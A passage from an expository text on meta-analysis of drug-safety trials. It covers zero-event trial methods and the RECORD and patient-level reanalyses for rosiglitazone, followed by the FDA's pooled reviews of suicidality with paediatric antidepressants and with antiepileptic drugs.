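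The opposing argument is that a trial with no events is still informative. Suppose the control risk is 0.5%. If the drug is harmless, the trial would average 0.5 events among the controls and 1.0 among the treated, so the chance of seeing none is e^−1.5, or 22%. If the drug doubles the risk, the chance falls to e^−2.5, or 8%. An empty trial is therefore 2.7 times as likely if the drug is harmless. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) take this side in *Exact Inference for Common Odds Ratio in Meta-Analysis with Zero-Total-Event Studies*, citing earlier work showing that discarding these trials reduces statistical power.

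The disagreement is essentially about the control risk. If it were 0.01% instead of 0.5%, the chance of a trial with no events would be 97% with a harmless drug and 95% with a harmful one, so such a trial would barely help distinguish the two. Analysts can't estimate the control risk from a trial with no events, so they have to use an estimate from the other trials, which is reasonable only if the patients were similar.

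If patients have a 1% risk of an event, a trial of 1,000 patients has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of recording none. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ZIBGLMM*, reason that a large trial with no events has probably recruited people at almost no risk, while a small one may have recorded none by luck. Their model estimates the share of trials whose patients were at near-zero risk. They recommend it only for pools of roughly ten trials or more, because it is too complex for fewer. They also compared analyses with and without zero-event trials in 1,111 published meta-analyses, and found that the estimated effect could change considerably.

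Singh and Loke raised a more basic objection in their reply to Friedrich and colleagues, which was that a zero may mean either that no events occurred or that nobody reported them. GSK's summaries did not define a heart attack, and no statistical model of them could show which was the case. Treating unreported events as evidence of safety would be worse than leaving the trial out.

In *Rosiglitazone Revisited*, Nissen and Wolski (2010) answered their critics with an updated pool of 56 trials and 35,531 patients, which now included RECORD. The odds ratio was 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) for heart attack and 1.03 (0.78 to 1.36) for cardiovascular death. Without RECORD, the odds ratios were 1.39 (1.02 to 1.89) and 1.46 (0.92 to 2.33). To include trials with no events, they also grouped trials that had the same ratio of treated patients to controls and added up the totals within each group. This method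 avoids Simpson's paradox and counts patients from trials with no events in the denominators. The odds ratio for heart attack was again 1.28 (1.01 to 1.62).

That agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the ratio could hardly have changed. If every trial in a group assigned two patients to the drug for each control, then by chance two-thirds of the events should occur in patients taking the drug, however many event-free patients the analyst adds.

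### Models that need no correction

Exact methods avoid the correction by calculating the probability of every way the events could have divided between the groups. If trials have two treated patients per control and three patients have heart attacks, the probability that all three were taking the drug is (2/3)³, or about 30%, even if the drug is harmless. Analysts repeat the calculation for each possible odds ratio and keep those that make the actual result reasonably likely. Chen and colleagues extend this to trials with no events by simulating sets of trials and keeping the odds ratios that could have produced the real set.

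Poisson models work with the rate of events. The version that Gronsbell and colleagues use reduces to the division of events described above, so trials with no events drop out. Binomial models work with the number of patients who had an event out of the number at risk, and zero is an ordinary value for that count. In the beta-binomial version, the underlying risk varies from trial to trial, and a group with no events suggests a low risk.

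The standard beta-binomial model pools the control groups across trials before linking them to the treated groups, which discards the information about which patients were randomised together. Mathes, Schulz and Kuss (2026), in *A beta-binomial model respecting randomization*, built a version that keeps each trial's groups together and compared the two in simulated meta-analyses. The results were usually similar. The older version gave implausible answers mainly when trial sizes varied widely, for example with three trials of about 100 people and one of 1,000, but it did better when the true effects varied a great deal. Conventional inverse-variance pooling with a correction showed the strongest bias. They suggest the newer version as the general choice, and that seems right for rosiglitazone, which had two very large trials among dozens of small ones.

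Bayesian models combine the data with a prior, a statement, made before seeing the results, of which effects are plausible. They also handle zero event counts without a correction, but when events are few, the prior can determine the result. Chen and colleagues quote critics who say Bayesian approaches "may raise more questions than they settle".

Röver, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Random‐Effects Meta‐Analysis of Aggregate Data on Clinical Events*, applied a Bayesian random-effects model to data that the FDA had received by 2010. The data came from 54 trials, a different set from Friedrich's, and covered a broader outcome, major cardiovascular events. Fifteen of the trials had no events, and 21 had events in only one group. The model uses each group's length of follow-up and its numbers of patients, events, deaths from those events and dropouts. Dropouts matter because in 66% of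 the trials a larger share of the controls than of the rosiglitazone patients left early, which gave the controls less time to have a recorded event. The analysts could also use control groups from 64 trials of other drugs to estimate the background risk.

The prior made little difference with 54 trials. Changing the prior for how much the treatment effect varied between trials, from very vague to quite restrictive, narrowed the interval by 5.4%, compared with 18.4% in a pool of nine cancer trials.

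### One effect or many

Röver's team ran the model once with a single effect for all trials and once with an effect that varied between trials (random effects). The random-effects version gave wider intervals and generally smaller hazard ratios, because the trials with large increases in risk tended to be the larger ones, which get less weight in that version than in the single-effect one.

Conventional random-effects methods may not show this. In Gronsbell and colleagues' reanalysis, the fixed-effect and random-effects Peto results were identical because the estimated variation between trials was zero, as it often is when events are rare. Rücker and Schumacher point out that the estimate was zero even though the trials obviously differed in design.

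To see what is at stake, Röver and colleagues simulated a drug programme with six trials and 1,425 patients. They varied how far the true effects were spread out, measured as the standard deviation of the log hazard ratio. At 0.4, a drug that is harmless on average has a true ratio between 0.67 and 1.49 in about two-thirds of trials. These are the results with vague priors:

| Spread of true effects | False alarms, fixed effect | False alarms, random effects | Average ratio of 1.28 detected, fixed effect | Average ratio of 1.28 detected, random effects |
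|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 1.2% | 51% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 10.2% | 1.7% | 55% | 23% |
| 0.4 | 27.8% | 2.9% | 62% | 12% |
| 0.8 | 54.1% | 2.8% | 73% | 7% |

The fixed-effect model produces many false alarms when the effects differ, so its higher detection rates in the lower rows mean little. The random-effects model rarely produces a false alarm, but it misses a 28% average increase in risk at least 70% of the time. That is a poor detection rate for a safety check, and a sponsor who reported only the random-effects result could make it seem that there was no evidence of a real harm.

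Gronsbell and colleagues challenge the common advice that, with sparse data, detecting a signal matters more than modelling variation between trials. In their simulations where effects varied widely between trials, every standard method they tested gave too many false positives, and for most of them the false-positive rate rose with the number of trials. Their exact random-effects method kept the rate at or below 5%.

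The exact method gave a p-value of 0.047 for heart attack and 0.010 for cardiovascular death when applied to rosiglitazone. In 2007, the evidence had been weaker for cardiovascular death than for heart attack. The order changed because the exact method gives every trial with an event the same weight, so the small trials together outweigh DREAM and ADOPT. An ordinary fixed-effect analysis without those two trials shows the same pattern, with a confidence interval of 1.17 to 4.91 for cardiovascular death and 0.88 to 2.39 for heart attack. The exact method is better for testing whether there is a difference than for measuring its size, because its adjustment for control groups with no events pushes the estimate away from no effect.

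### Fixing the method before seeing the results

Across these reanalyses, p-values for heart attack ranged from 0.01 to nearly 0.18 on largely the same data. An analyst who had seen the results could have chosen a respectable method to get either a statistically significant result or a nonsignificant one. Singh and Loke therefore thought exact p-values deserved less attention and the direction of the estimates, nearly all of which pointed to harm, deserved more. That is sensible, but the reanalyses share most of their data, as did the earlier pools from GSK and the FDA, so their agreement doesn't rule out chance.

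Researchers have not settled on a standard either. *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses* compared reviews of harms from 2015–2020 with earlier ones. More of the recent reviews kept trials with no events in either group, mainly by using continuity corrections or risk differences, though the change could have been due to chance. Reviews that reported a protocol did not clearly differ from those that did not.

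Before anyone counts events, the protocol should specify the groups to compare, the outcome, the effect measure, how to handle trials with no events, and the statistical model. It should also name one combination of these choices as the main analysis. For a harm this rare, a reasonable main analysis would be a Peto or uncorrected Mantel-Haenszel odds ratio, with the Peto method used only for trials whose groups are similar in size. The analysts should then run the alternatives, including a risk difference, an exact or beta-binomial model, and a random-effects model, and publish every result next to the main one.

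## Rosiglitazone: the large trial and the patient-level data

The 2007 meta-analysis estimated that the odds of a heart attack were 43% higher on rosiglitazone, based on 158 heart attacks, few of which had been adjudicated. A large trial designed to measure cardiovascular events could improve on that estimate, as could GSK's records of individual patients. Outside researchers eventually analyzed both. The results confirmed that rosiglitazone causes heart failure, but only partly resolved whether it increases the risk of heart attacks.

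### RECORD

In 2000, European regulators asked for a long-term study of heart disease and deaths, as *Thiazolidinediones* recounts. The resulting trial, RECORD, enrolled 4,447 people with type 2 diabetes who were already taking metformin or a sulfonylurea. Half added rosiglitazone, and the other half added whichever of the two older drugs they were not yet taking. The trial was open-label, meaning patients and doctors knew who was on which drug.

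RECORD's main outcome was a first hospital admission for cardiovascular disease, or death from it. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* (Xu and Rajaratnam, 2017) reports a hazard ratio of 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.16) after an average of 5.5 years. RECORD was a non-inferiority trial, and it succeeded because the top of the confidence interval was below 1.20, the limit fixed in advance.

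But the main outcome combined events that moved in different directions. Heart failure roughly doubled on rosiglitazone (hazard ratio 2.10, 1.35 to 3.27), while strokes fell, though not significantly. Heart attacks occurred in 64 people on rosiglitazone and 56 in the control group (hazard ratio 1.14, 0.80 to 1.63).

That interval contains both 1 and 1.43, so RECORD is compatible both with no effect on heart attacks and with the 43% increase estimated in 2007. The trial recorded too few heart attacks to distinguish between the two. With 120 events split about evenly, the standard error of the log ratio is roughly 2/√120, or 0.18. A 43% increase is a log ratio of 0.36, or about two standard errors from zero, so if the 2007 estimate had been right, RECORD would have had only about an even chance of a significant result. The trial's planners had assumed that about 11% of patients a year would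 reach the main outcome, but by an interim analysis in 2007 the rate was closer to 2.5%.

RECORD was more informative about cardiovascular deaths. Its ratio was 0.84, and the whole interval (0.59 to 1.18) is well below the 2007 estimate of 1.64. The 2007 estimate was based on 61 deaths and RECORD's on 131, so the earlier figure was probably too high.

The choice of control drugs complicates all of these ratios, as naproxen did for rofecoxib. Xu and Rajaratnam cite pooled trials in which metformin reduced cardiovascular events compared with placebo or no treatment, and others in which more people died on sulfonylureas. RECORD can show how rosiglitazone compares with those two drugs, which a doctor choosing among the three needs to know, but not how it compares with a placebo.

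### What an open-label trial can miss

A committee that did not know who was taking rosiglitazone adjudicated RECORD's events, but it reviewed only the deaths and hospital admissions reported by doctors at the trial sites, who did know. A doctor worried about rosiglitazone might send a patient with chest pain to hospital sooner, and one who believed in the drug might not report a borderline case. In 2010 the FDA's outside advisers raised the concern that the trial's low event rate reflected poor detection and processing of events.

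Missed events matter more in a non-inferiority trial than in an ordinary one. As with rofecoxib, errors that affect both groups alike push the ratio towards 1. A sponsor trying to show a difference has a reason to prevent such carelessness because it makes success less likely, but it makes success more likely when the trial is meant to show the absence of a difference.

The FDA required GSK to commission a second review of every death, heart attack and stroke. GSK hired the Duke Clinical Research Institute, an academic centre that runs large trials. Duke's committee included no GSK representatives or members of the original committee, according to Lopes's (2013) account of the methods. *Results of a reevaluation of cardiovascular outcomes in the RECORD trial* (Mahaffey, Hafley and colleagues, 2013) reports the committee's findings.

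Duke's staff searched the trial database with a computer program and then read the case forms by hand, looking for possible events. They found 2,101 suspected heart attacks. After they removed duplicates and false leads, doctors reviewed 1,474 of them and confirmed heart attacks in 128 people.

| Outcome | Original count, rosiglitazone v control | Hazard ratio | Duke's count | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
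| Heart attack | 64 v 56 | 1.14 (0.80 to 1.63) | 68 v 60 | 1.13 (0.80 to 1.59) |
| Stroke | 46 v 63 | 0.72 (0.49 to 1.06) | 50 v 63 | 0.79 (0.54 to 1.14) |
| Death from cardiovascular or unknown cause | 60 v 71 | 0.84 (0.59 to 1.18) | 88 v 96 | 0.90 (0.68 to 1.21) |
| Death from any cause | 136 v 157 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) | 139 v 160 | 0.86 (0.68 to 1.08) |

The two committees disagreed on how to classify 52 of the 251 deaths that both reviewed. Many of these patients had cancer and died long after their last examination. The original committee tended to attribute their deaths to the cancer, while Duke's recorded the cause as unknown, and the analysis counted unknown causes as cardiovascular. The disagreements were spread about equally across both groups, so the ratios barely changed.

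The review answered the charge that the original committee had judged the cases unfairly, but it could do little to find events that were never recorded in the files. Nissen raised this objection before the FDA's advisers met in 2013. NEJM (2013) reported that he doubted the review could confirm the drug's safety, because GSK had supplied the files and the trial was not blinded.

Duke tried to fill the gaps, but many trial sites had disbanded their research teams, and some countries' rules barred access to patients' records. The effort added 328 patient-years to a total of nearly 26,000. Follow-up for heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death remained incomplete for about one patient in six. Duke's doctors judged that the files held enough information to classify 78% of the heart attacks but only 45.5% of the deaths.

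The difference in heart attacks would have been statistically significant if 16 more people on rosiglitazone, and no more in the control group, had had one. About 340 people on rosiglitazone had incomplete follow-up. For 16 of them to have had unrecorded heart attacks, their risk during the missing months would have to be 50% higher than everyone else's over the whole trial. That is possible, since people often leave trials because they are ill, but it would also require that no one who left the control group had an unrecorded heart attack.

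### Suspended, restricted, released

In 2010 the European Medicines Agency suspended rosiglitazone. The FDA kept the drug on the market, but between 2010 and 2011 it restricted supply to specialty mail-order pharmacies. The FDA also halted TIDE, a GSK trial of rosiglitazone's cardiovascular effects.

In November 2013, after Duke's review, the FDA largely lifted the restrictions and told GSK to remove the boxed warning about heart attacks. Iczkovitz, Dhalla and Ross Terres (2015), who all worked for GSK, summarize the FDA's reasoning in *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*. The agency had found no statistically significant difference between rosiglitazone and older diabetes drugs in deaths or major cardiovascular events, apart from heart failure.

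RECORD's heart attack ratio had hardly changed, from 1.14 when the FDA imposed the restrictions to 1.13 when it lifted them. Duke's review had made the trial's conduct more credible but had not made its heart attack result more precise. Mahaffey's team pointed out that an increase of around 60% remained possible and that the definitive test would be a large, double-blind randomised trial, but TIDE was still on hold.

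By then hardly anyone was taking the drug, so the FDA's decision had little practical effect. In Canada, where regulators had required written consent from patients since late 2010, the number of users fell from 190,840 in May 2007 to 6,349 in December 2012. Europe's suspension was still in force in 2020. Europe's caution is easier to defend because patients could take pioglitazone, a similar drug without the same suspicion about heart attacks.

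### Inside GSK's files

In 2013 GSK also launched a website where outside researchers could apply for patient-level data. For *Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020), Wallach, Wang and colleagues requested data from 59 trials and found 33 usable, with 21,156 patients. Joseph Ross, a member of the team, had led the 2009 analysis of Merck's rofecoxib data.

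The researchers read each trial's coded list of adverse events and chose the terms that counted as a heart attack, heart failure or death. Their main outcome, which combined all three, was more common on rosiglitazone (odds ratio 1.33, 1.09 to 1.61). Most of the excess came from heart failure, which affected 122 people on rosiglitazone and 80 controls (odds ratio 1.54, 1.14 to 2.09).

There were 147 heart attacks on rosiglitazone and 133 among the controls. The main estimate was an odds ratio of 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51), which came from a random-effects model with 0.5 added to the counts in trials where one group had no events. Wallach's team also used the Peto method, as Nissen and Wolski had in 2007, and tried several sets of trials:

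| Trials included | Random effects, 0.5 added | Peto |
|---|---|---|
| 33 with patient-level data | 1.17 (0.92 to 1.51) | 1.30 (1.02 to 1.67) |
| The same, plus 103 with summary data | 1.09 (0.88 to 1.35) | 1.19 (0.96 to 1.48) |
| All of these, plus RECORD | 1.08 (0.92 to 1.26) | 1.13 (0.97 to 1.32) |

Adding a half tends to pull the ratio towards 1, so the first column probably understates the risk somewhat. But the ratio falls in both columns as trials are added. The Peto results imply an odds ratio of about 0.9 (interval roughly 0.6 to 1.4) for the 103 trials with only summary data. Those trials contributed just 83 heart attacks, so the gap between them and the other 33 trials could easily be due to chance.

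Wallach and colleagues offer other explanations. Most of these trials were small, with a high or unclear risk of bias, and some began after the 2007 scare, when investigators may have avoided enrolling people with heart disease. Because including the trials could dilute a real effect with poor data and excluding them could discard good evidence, it makes sense to publish both estimates, as Wallach's team did.

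### More heart attacks, but which ones?

Wallach's team could compare its counts with GSK's public summaries for 29 trials. In 26 of them, the patient-level files contained more heart attacks than the summaries. The researchers took this as a sign that safety analyses may need patient-level data to classify events accurately.

RECORD gives a reason to be careful about that conclusion. Wallach's team counted 325 heart attacks in its patient-level files, 167 on rosiglitazone and 158 in the control group. Duke's committee had confirmed heart attacks in only 128 people. If those 128 are all among the 325, the other 197 divide 99 to 98. Mislabelled events would divide about evenly, because coding errors don't depend on which drug the patient took. Some of the 197 may have been real heart attacks, since the files included observation after the trial ended, but counting all 197 lowers RECORD's ratio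 from 1.13 to about 1.06.

Finding more heart attacks therefore doesn't necessarily make the count more accurate, because reading adverse-event codes is different from adjudicating events. Where Wallach's team had both patient-level and summary data for the same trials, the pooled ratios were broadly similar with either.

Unlike trial totals, the patient-level files let the team apply one definition across every trial, separate heart failure from heart attacks, and avoid counting a person twice in the combined outcome. Among patients on rosiglitazone, the separate counts of heart attacks, heart failure and deaths add up to 306, but the combined count is 274 because some patients had more than one of these events.

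But Wallach's team, like Nissen and Wolski, calculated odds ratios, which do not correct for the longer follow-up of rosiglitazone patients in ADOPT. Patient-level data would allow that correction if the files included reliable dates. They could not supply the missing outcomes of patients lost to follow-up, and in 30 of the 34 trials with patient-level data (RECORD included), Wallach's team rated the risk of bias from incomplete outcome data as high or unclear.

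### The missing deaths

After the article appeared, a reader questioned the numbers of events in ADOPT and RECORD. The researchers rechecked their counts and found they had missed deaths in four trials, including ADOPT. They corrected the paper in 2021. Wallach, Krumholz and Ross, in *The opportunities (and challenges) of using shared clinical trial data*, describe what went wrong.

Sponsors share a trial's data as a set of linked files rather than one table with a row for each patient. Baseline details are in one file, follow-up visits in another and adverse events in a third, and deaths sometimes have a separate file. For three of the four trials, the researchers had no death file and had to find deaths among the adverse events, where one trial might record a "death" and another a "fatal outcome". For ADOPT, they think GSK probably supplied an incomplete death file, which can happen when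 a company removes details that might identify patients.

The original article counted only 60 deaths across all 33 trials, but ADOPT's full study report lists 96 on its own. The 2020 death estimates are therefore not reliable enough to quote. The error also affects the odds ratio of 1.33 for the combined outcome, which includes deaths. If the missing deaths were spread evenly between the groups, including them would bring the ratio closer to 1. The data on heart attacks and heart failure came from the adverse-event files, so the separate estimates for those outcomes are less affected. The researchers say their overall conclusions about rosiglitazone still hold.

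The original article had also reported fewer cardiovascular deaths in the patient-level files than in GSK's summaries for five trials, and gave this as a reason to prefer the files. The missing records may account for at least part of that difference.

By the time the questions arrived, the researchers no longer had access to the data. They had worked on a secure server and could take away only their code and summary results. Their agreement with GSK had expired around the time they submitted the article, and GSK was moving its data to another platform. They could reapply for access, but they could not rerun their analysis on the original files to find out whether the mistake was theirs or GSK's.

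Wallach and colleagues want platforms to keep the files and code available for a reasonable period, such as five years after publication. They also want sponsors to prepare a standard-format file of deaths for every trial. In the meantime, they advise researchers to compare their death counts with published ones before submitting. That check would have caught the problem in ADOPT, though it doesn't always show which source is right. For one of the other trials, the public registry and GSK's study report both listed 15 deaths, while a newly supplied data file listed 14.

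### Heart failure and heart attack

Rosiglitazone causes heart failure. RECORD alone might have left some doubt, because doctors who knew that the drug makes patients retain fluid could have diagnosed heart failure more readily in people taking it. Xu and Rajaratnam also cite a meta-analysis of 29 placebo-controlled trials of rosiglitazone's drug class, in which the odds of heart failure were 59% higher on treatment (34% to 89%). In observational studies pooled in *The risk of heart failure*, people on rosiglitazone had 1.42 times the risk of people on metformin (1.21 to 1.66). All of these analyses found an increase, though its size varied, with a rise of about half in Wallach's pool and a doubling in RECORD.

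For heart attacks, the most complete estimate would combine all the trials but use Duke's adjudicated count for RECORD instead of the 325 coded events. Combining Wallach's Peto estimate for the other 136 trials (1.19) with Duke's ratio (1.13) gives about 1.17, with an interval from 0.98 to 1.41. This calculation is rough because it mixes odds ratios with a hazard ratio.

Rosiglitazone therefore probably raises the risk of a heart attack by about 10% to 30%, though it may not raise it at all. The 43% increase reported in 2007 now looks too high. Nissen and Wolski's update, which included RECORD, had lowered their estimate to 28% by 2010.

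The two harms differ more in absolute terms. Over RECORD's five and a half years, Duke's counts imply about 4 extra heart attacks for every 1,000 people on rosiglitazone, though the range includes zero. Wallach's counts from the same trial imply about 26 extra cases of heart failure per 1,000. Those cases come from unadjudicated codes, so the true number may be lower. Still, heart failure was the clearer danger throughout, and the FDA had been warning about it since 2001.

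## Antidepressants in children: pooling trials from several companies

Merck and GSK each pooled trials of their own drug. In 2003 the FDA needed to find out whether a group of competing drugs, antidepressants, made some children and teenagers suicidal. The suspicion arose over paroxetine, the GSK drug at issue in the New York lawsuit of 2004. Paroxetine is a selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor (SSRI), as are fluoxetine (Prozac) and sertraline (Zoloft). While reviewing one paediatric trial of paroxetine, FDA staff found apparently suicidal events filed under "emotional lability".

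The FDA asked the makers of nine antidepressants to search their paediatric trials. Eight companies sold the nine drugs in the United States. Hammad led the agency's analysis in 2004 and published it in 2006 with his FDA colleagues Laughren and Racoosin, as *Suicidality in Pediatric Patients Treated With Antidepressant Drugs*. They pooled 24 trials with 4,582 patients. Industry ran 23 of the trials, and the National Institute of Mental Health ran the other, a trial of fluoxetine known as TADS. Most of the trials dated from the late 1990s and lasted 4 to 16 weeks, according to Psychiatric News' *FDA Officials Explain Route To Antidepressant Warnings* (2006). Sixteen trials treated depression, and the rest treated obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), anxiety or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

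### One search for every company

Following FDA instructions, each company searched its adverse event records for the same text fragments, such as "overdos", "hang" and "slash", then removed obvious false hits, such as "gas" in "gastrointestinal". The companies found 114 possibly suicidal events and classed most of them as suicide attempts. But the FDA had not defined a suicide attempt, and one event they classed as an attempt was a patient slapping herself in the face.

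The FDA therefore commissioned researchers at Columbia University to classify the events again. They widened the search to every accidental injury, overdose and serious adverse event, so reviewers could not assume a case was suicidal. This raised the total to 427 events. The companies wrote a short account of each event. The FDA and Columbia then removed anything that might bias a reviewer, including the drug, the company, the treatment group, the diagnosis and the event's original label.

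Nine outside experts on suicide reviewed these accounts, with three rating each event. To count as a suicide attempt, an event had to involve some intent to die, which the experts could infer from the circumstances. All three agreed on 86% of the events, and they settled the rest by discussion. Four FDA reviewers who were not suicide specialists later rated a sample weighted towards difficult cases and agreed with the experts 89% of the time.

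The experts added 26 cases that the companies had missed and dropped 12 that the companies had included. One of the new cases was an 11-year-old who had held a knife to his wrist, which the trial had recorded only as an "exacerbation of major depressive disorder". The number of patients counted as having attempted suicide fell from 78 to 34.

For a later review of antiepileptic drugs, the FDA specified the format of the data as well as the search. *Statistical Review and Evaluation Antiepileptic Drugs and Suicidality* (2008) describes two files each sponsor had to submit. One file held a record for each event and a record coded 0 for each patient who had none, with the patient's age, sex, treatment and the date of any event. The other described each trial's design, length and group sizes. An FDA medical officer could then join the files from 11 drugs into one dataset. Getting the data took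 four rounds of letters, from March 2005 to January 2007.

The letters were requests, but companies that need the FDA's approval to sell their drugs have good reason to comply. Nissen had no such leverage over GSK when he asked for its patient-level data on rosiglitazone.

### A doubling that single trials missed

The main outcome combined suicide attempts, preparations for an attempt and suicidal thoughts. In the pooled data, the risk roughly doubled (risk ratio 1.95, 95% confidence interval 1.28 to 2.98). Hammad and colleagues expressed this as one to three extra cases for every 100 patients treated.

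None of the 4,582 patients in the 24 trials died by suicide. The true risk could still have been as high as about 1 in 1,500, so the drugs could have doubled or halved the risk of suicide without these trials showing it.

Four trials had no suicide-related events. In the other 20, the risk ratio ranged from 0.30 in a fluoxetine trial to 10.15 in a venlafaxine trial. Only the TADS result, a ratio of 4.62, was statistically significant by itself. One significant result in 20 is about what chance would produce if all the drugs were harmless, so counting significant trials would not have suggested a problem. The 24 trials averaged five events each, and with five events a ratio has to reach nearly 6 to be significant.

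Leaving out TADS lowers the pooled ratio to about 1.8, with an interval of roughly 1.2 to 2.8. The result remains significant without its most striking trial, unlike the pooled rofecoxib result, which lost significance without VIGOR.

Andrew Mosholder, an FDA epidemiologist, had reached a similar result before the experts reviewed the events. He pooled 22 trials with 4,250 patients and found that the risk was nearly twice as high on antidepressants, as MDedge reported. The FDA cancelled his testimony at a hearing in February 2004 to allow time for more analysis, and Congress opened investigations into the decision. The expert review hardly changed the result, but made it more credible.

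### What competitors' trials add

None of the nine drugs had more than six paediatric trials. At five events per trial, six trials would yield about 30 events, fewer than half of the 65 needed to detect a doubling reliably. A company that pooled only its own trials could easily have missed the harm.

Rival companies' trials also help to show whether a harm is a class effect, meaning one that similar drugs share, usually because they work in the same way. Doctors could switch patients to another SSRI if only paroxetine were harmful, but if the whole class were harmful, switching would not help, and a warning about one drug would just lead doctors to prescribe another with the same risk. Hammad and colleagues called the increase "a consistent finding across trials", and the FDA put its warning on all antidepressants.

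Comparisons between the drugs are much less reliable. Venlafaxine had the highest pooled ratio, 8.84, and was the only drug with a significant increase, while bupropion and nefazodone had no events. But nobody randomly assigned patients to one of these drugs rather than another. A drug tested in children with attention problems will probably have fewer suicidal events than one tested in depressed teenagers, even if the two are equally safe. The highest of several imprecise estimates is also usually too high, by chance. Even if all seven drugs with events were harmless, there would be up to a 30% chance that at least one differed significantly from placebo. Hammad and colleagues warned that their data could not support valid comparisons between the drugs.

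A larger pool can also show which patients are at risk. The FDA went on to pool trials in adults, and *The Revised Warning for Antidepressants and Suicidality* reports crude rates of suicidal thoughts or behaviour of 0.62% in patients on the drugs under study and 0.72% in those on placebo. The effect depended on age. The increase in adults under 25 was close to that in children, there was little overall effect between 25 and 64, and the risk fell in people aged 65 and over. In 2007 the FDA extended its warning to young adults.

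Pooling across companies has a drawback, because investigators differ in how they notice and record events. Suppose a trial has 10 suicidal events on the drug and 5 on placebo, but its investigators record only half of them in each group. The ratio is still 2, but the number of extra cases recorded falls from 5 to 2.5 and the estimate becomes less precise. If investigators notice a larger share of the events in one group than in the other, the ratio is wrong. As with the naproxen trials, pooling more trials with the same bias does not correct it.

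### Event reports against rating scales

The main objection to the FDA's analysis was that suicidal thoughts were more likely to go unrecorded in the placebo groups than in the drug groups. In most of the trials, investigators did not ask about suicidal thoughts as a safety check and usually learned of them only when a patient or parent brought them up. Patients on an antidepressant have more side effects, so they talk to trial staff more often and have more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. As in RECORD, the blinded reviewers could judge only the events that someone had recorded.

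In seventeen of the trials, clinicians had asked every patient about suicidal thoughts as part of a depression scale, which provided a check on the event reports. Psychiatric Times' *Relationship between antidepressant initiation and suicide risk* reports odds ratios of 0.93 (0.75 to 1.15) for new suicidal thoughts or behaviour and 0.92 (0.76 to 1.11) when worsening was also counted. The scale data showed no increase, and Hammad and colleagues could not explain why the event reports did.

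Both results could be right. If an antidepressant relieves suicidal thoughts in many patients and provokes them in a few, the average score on the scale may not change. A scale filled in at scheduled visits can also miss a crisis between visits, especially if the patient then leaves the trial.

The numbers also conflict less than they seem to. The interval for new suicidality is about as wide as we would expect from 340 cases split evenly between two groups. The top of that interval, a 15% increase, would then mean about 25 extra cases on the drugs. If half the patients in the FDA's pool took an antidepressant, one to three extra cases per 100 would mean 23 to 69 extra cases in total. The scale results therefore make a large increase unlikely but do not rule out a small one.

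### The independent pool of 2007

Bridge and colleagues pooled 27 trials in patients under 19, in *Clinical response and risk for reported suicidal ideation and suicide attempts* (2007). They included two large depression trials, with more than 700 patients, that the FDA had not had, as Psychiatric News' *Antidepressant Data Review Finds Benefits Trump Risks* noted. They also measured how many patients improved. These are the differences between drug and placebo per 100 patients, with 95% confidence intervals:

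| Condition | Trials | Extra patients who improved | Extra patients with suicidal thoughts or attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 15 | 11.0 (7.1 to 14.9) | 0.9 (−0.1 to 1.9) |
| OCD | 6 | 19.8 (13.0 to 26.6) | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Other anxiety disorders | 6 | 37.1 (22.5 to 51.7) | 0.7 (−0.4 to 1.8) |
| All | 27 | | 0.7 (0.1 to 1.3) |

The increase in suicidality was significant when all the trials were pooled, but not for any single condition. The estimates for the three conditions are close together, so the lack of significance within each is probably due to the smaller number of events. Again there were no suicides.

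Bridge and colleagues found a smaller increase than the FDA, 0.7 per 100 rather than one to three. The new trials may explain part of the gap, and the method of averaging may explain some of the rest. An inverse-variance average of risk differences gives more weight to trials with low event rates. A trial with a 1% event rate gets nearly four times the weight of an equally large trial with a 4% rate. If the team used these weights, as random-effects analyses usually do, the low-risk trials will have lowered the average.

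They concluded that the benefits appeared to be much greater than the risks. This conclusion is easiest to accept for anxiety, where about 50 more patients improved for each additional patient who became suicidal. The ratio was about 12 to 1 in depression, and among depressed children under 12, only fluoxetine worked better than placebo.

### Did the warning do harm?

The FDA issued an advisory in October 2003 and announced a boxed warning a year later. Critics argued that the warning would frighten families away from treatment and lead to more suicides. Prescriptions for under-18s fell by 5% and then 11% in the first two quarters of 2004 before levelling off, according to NEJM Clinician. The editorial *Antidepressants and Suicidal Behavior* (2007) noted that adolescent suicides rose by 18% in 2004, after a decade of decline. *Too Many Avoidable Suicides Occur Worldwide in Young Patients*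 attributes additional suicides to the warning.

The timing weakens that claim, because prescriptions fell before the boxed warning existed, though publicity about the risk could have had the same effect. National totals also do not show whether the young people who died had gone without treatment. *Duty to Warn*, a 2020 defence of the warning, traces the claim largely to one much-cited study from 2007. It also argues that a rise in suicidal thoughts matters even without any deaths, because such thoughts predict later attempts.

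The dispute continues. In October 2026 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced new patient information for antidepressants, including a card that warns of suicidal behaviour. A week later, Dawson and Pies (2026) argued in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that the evidence shows no increase in completed suicide among younger patients.

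### Antiepileptic drugs, 2008

The FDA's antiepileptic review pooled 199 placebo-controlled trials with 43,892 patients, and this time the agency fixed its statistical plan before analysing the data. Suicidal thoughts or behaviour occurred in 104 people on the drugs and 38 on placebo, an odds ratio of 1.80 (1.24 to 2.66), or about two extra cases per 1,000 patients. Four people killed themselves, all on a drug. The ratio was higher for suicidal behaviour (2.92) than for thoughts alone (1.45). If closer contact with trial staff explained the excess, it should have inflated reports of thoughts more than reports of attempts, so this pattern counts somewhat against that explanation. The sponsor of lamotrigine later submitted three more trials, with one case on the drug and eight on placebo, along with four cases missing from earlier trials. Including these data lowered the overall ratio to 1.55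 (1.09 to 2.21). The FDA left them out of its main analysis because it had told every sponsor not to submit ongoing trials, and it did not know what other companies might have finished since.

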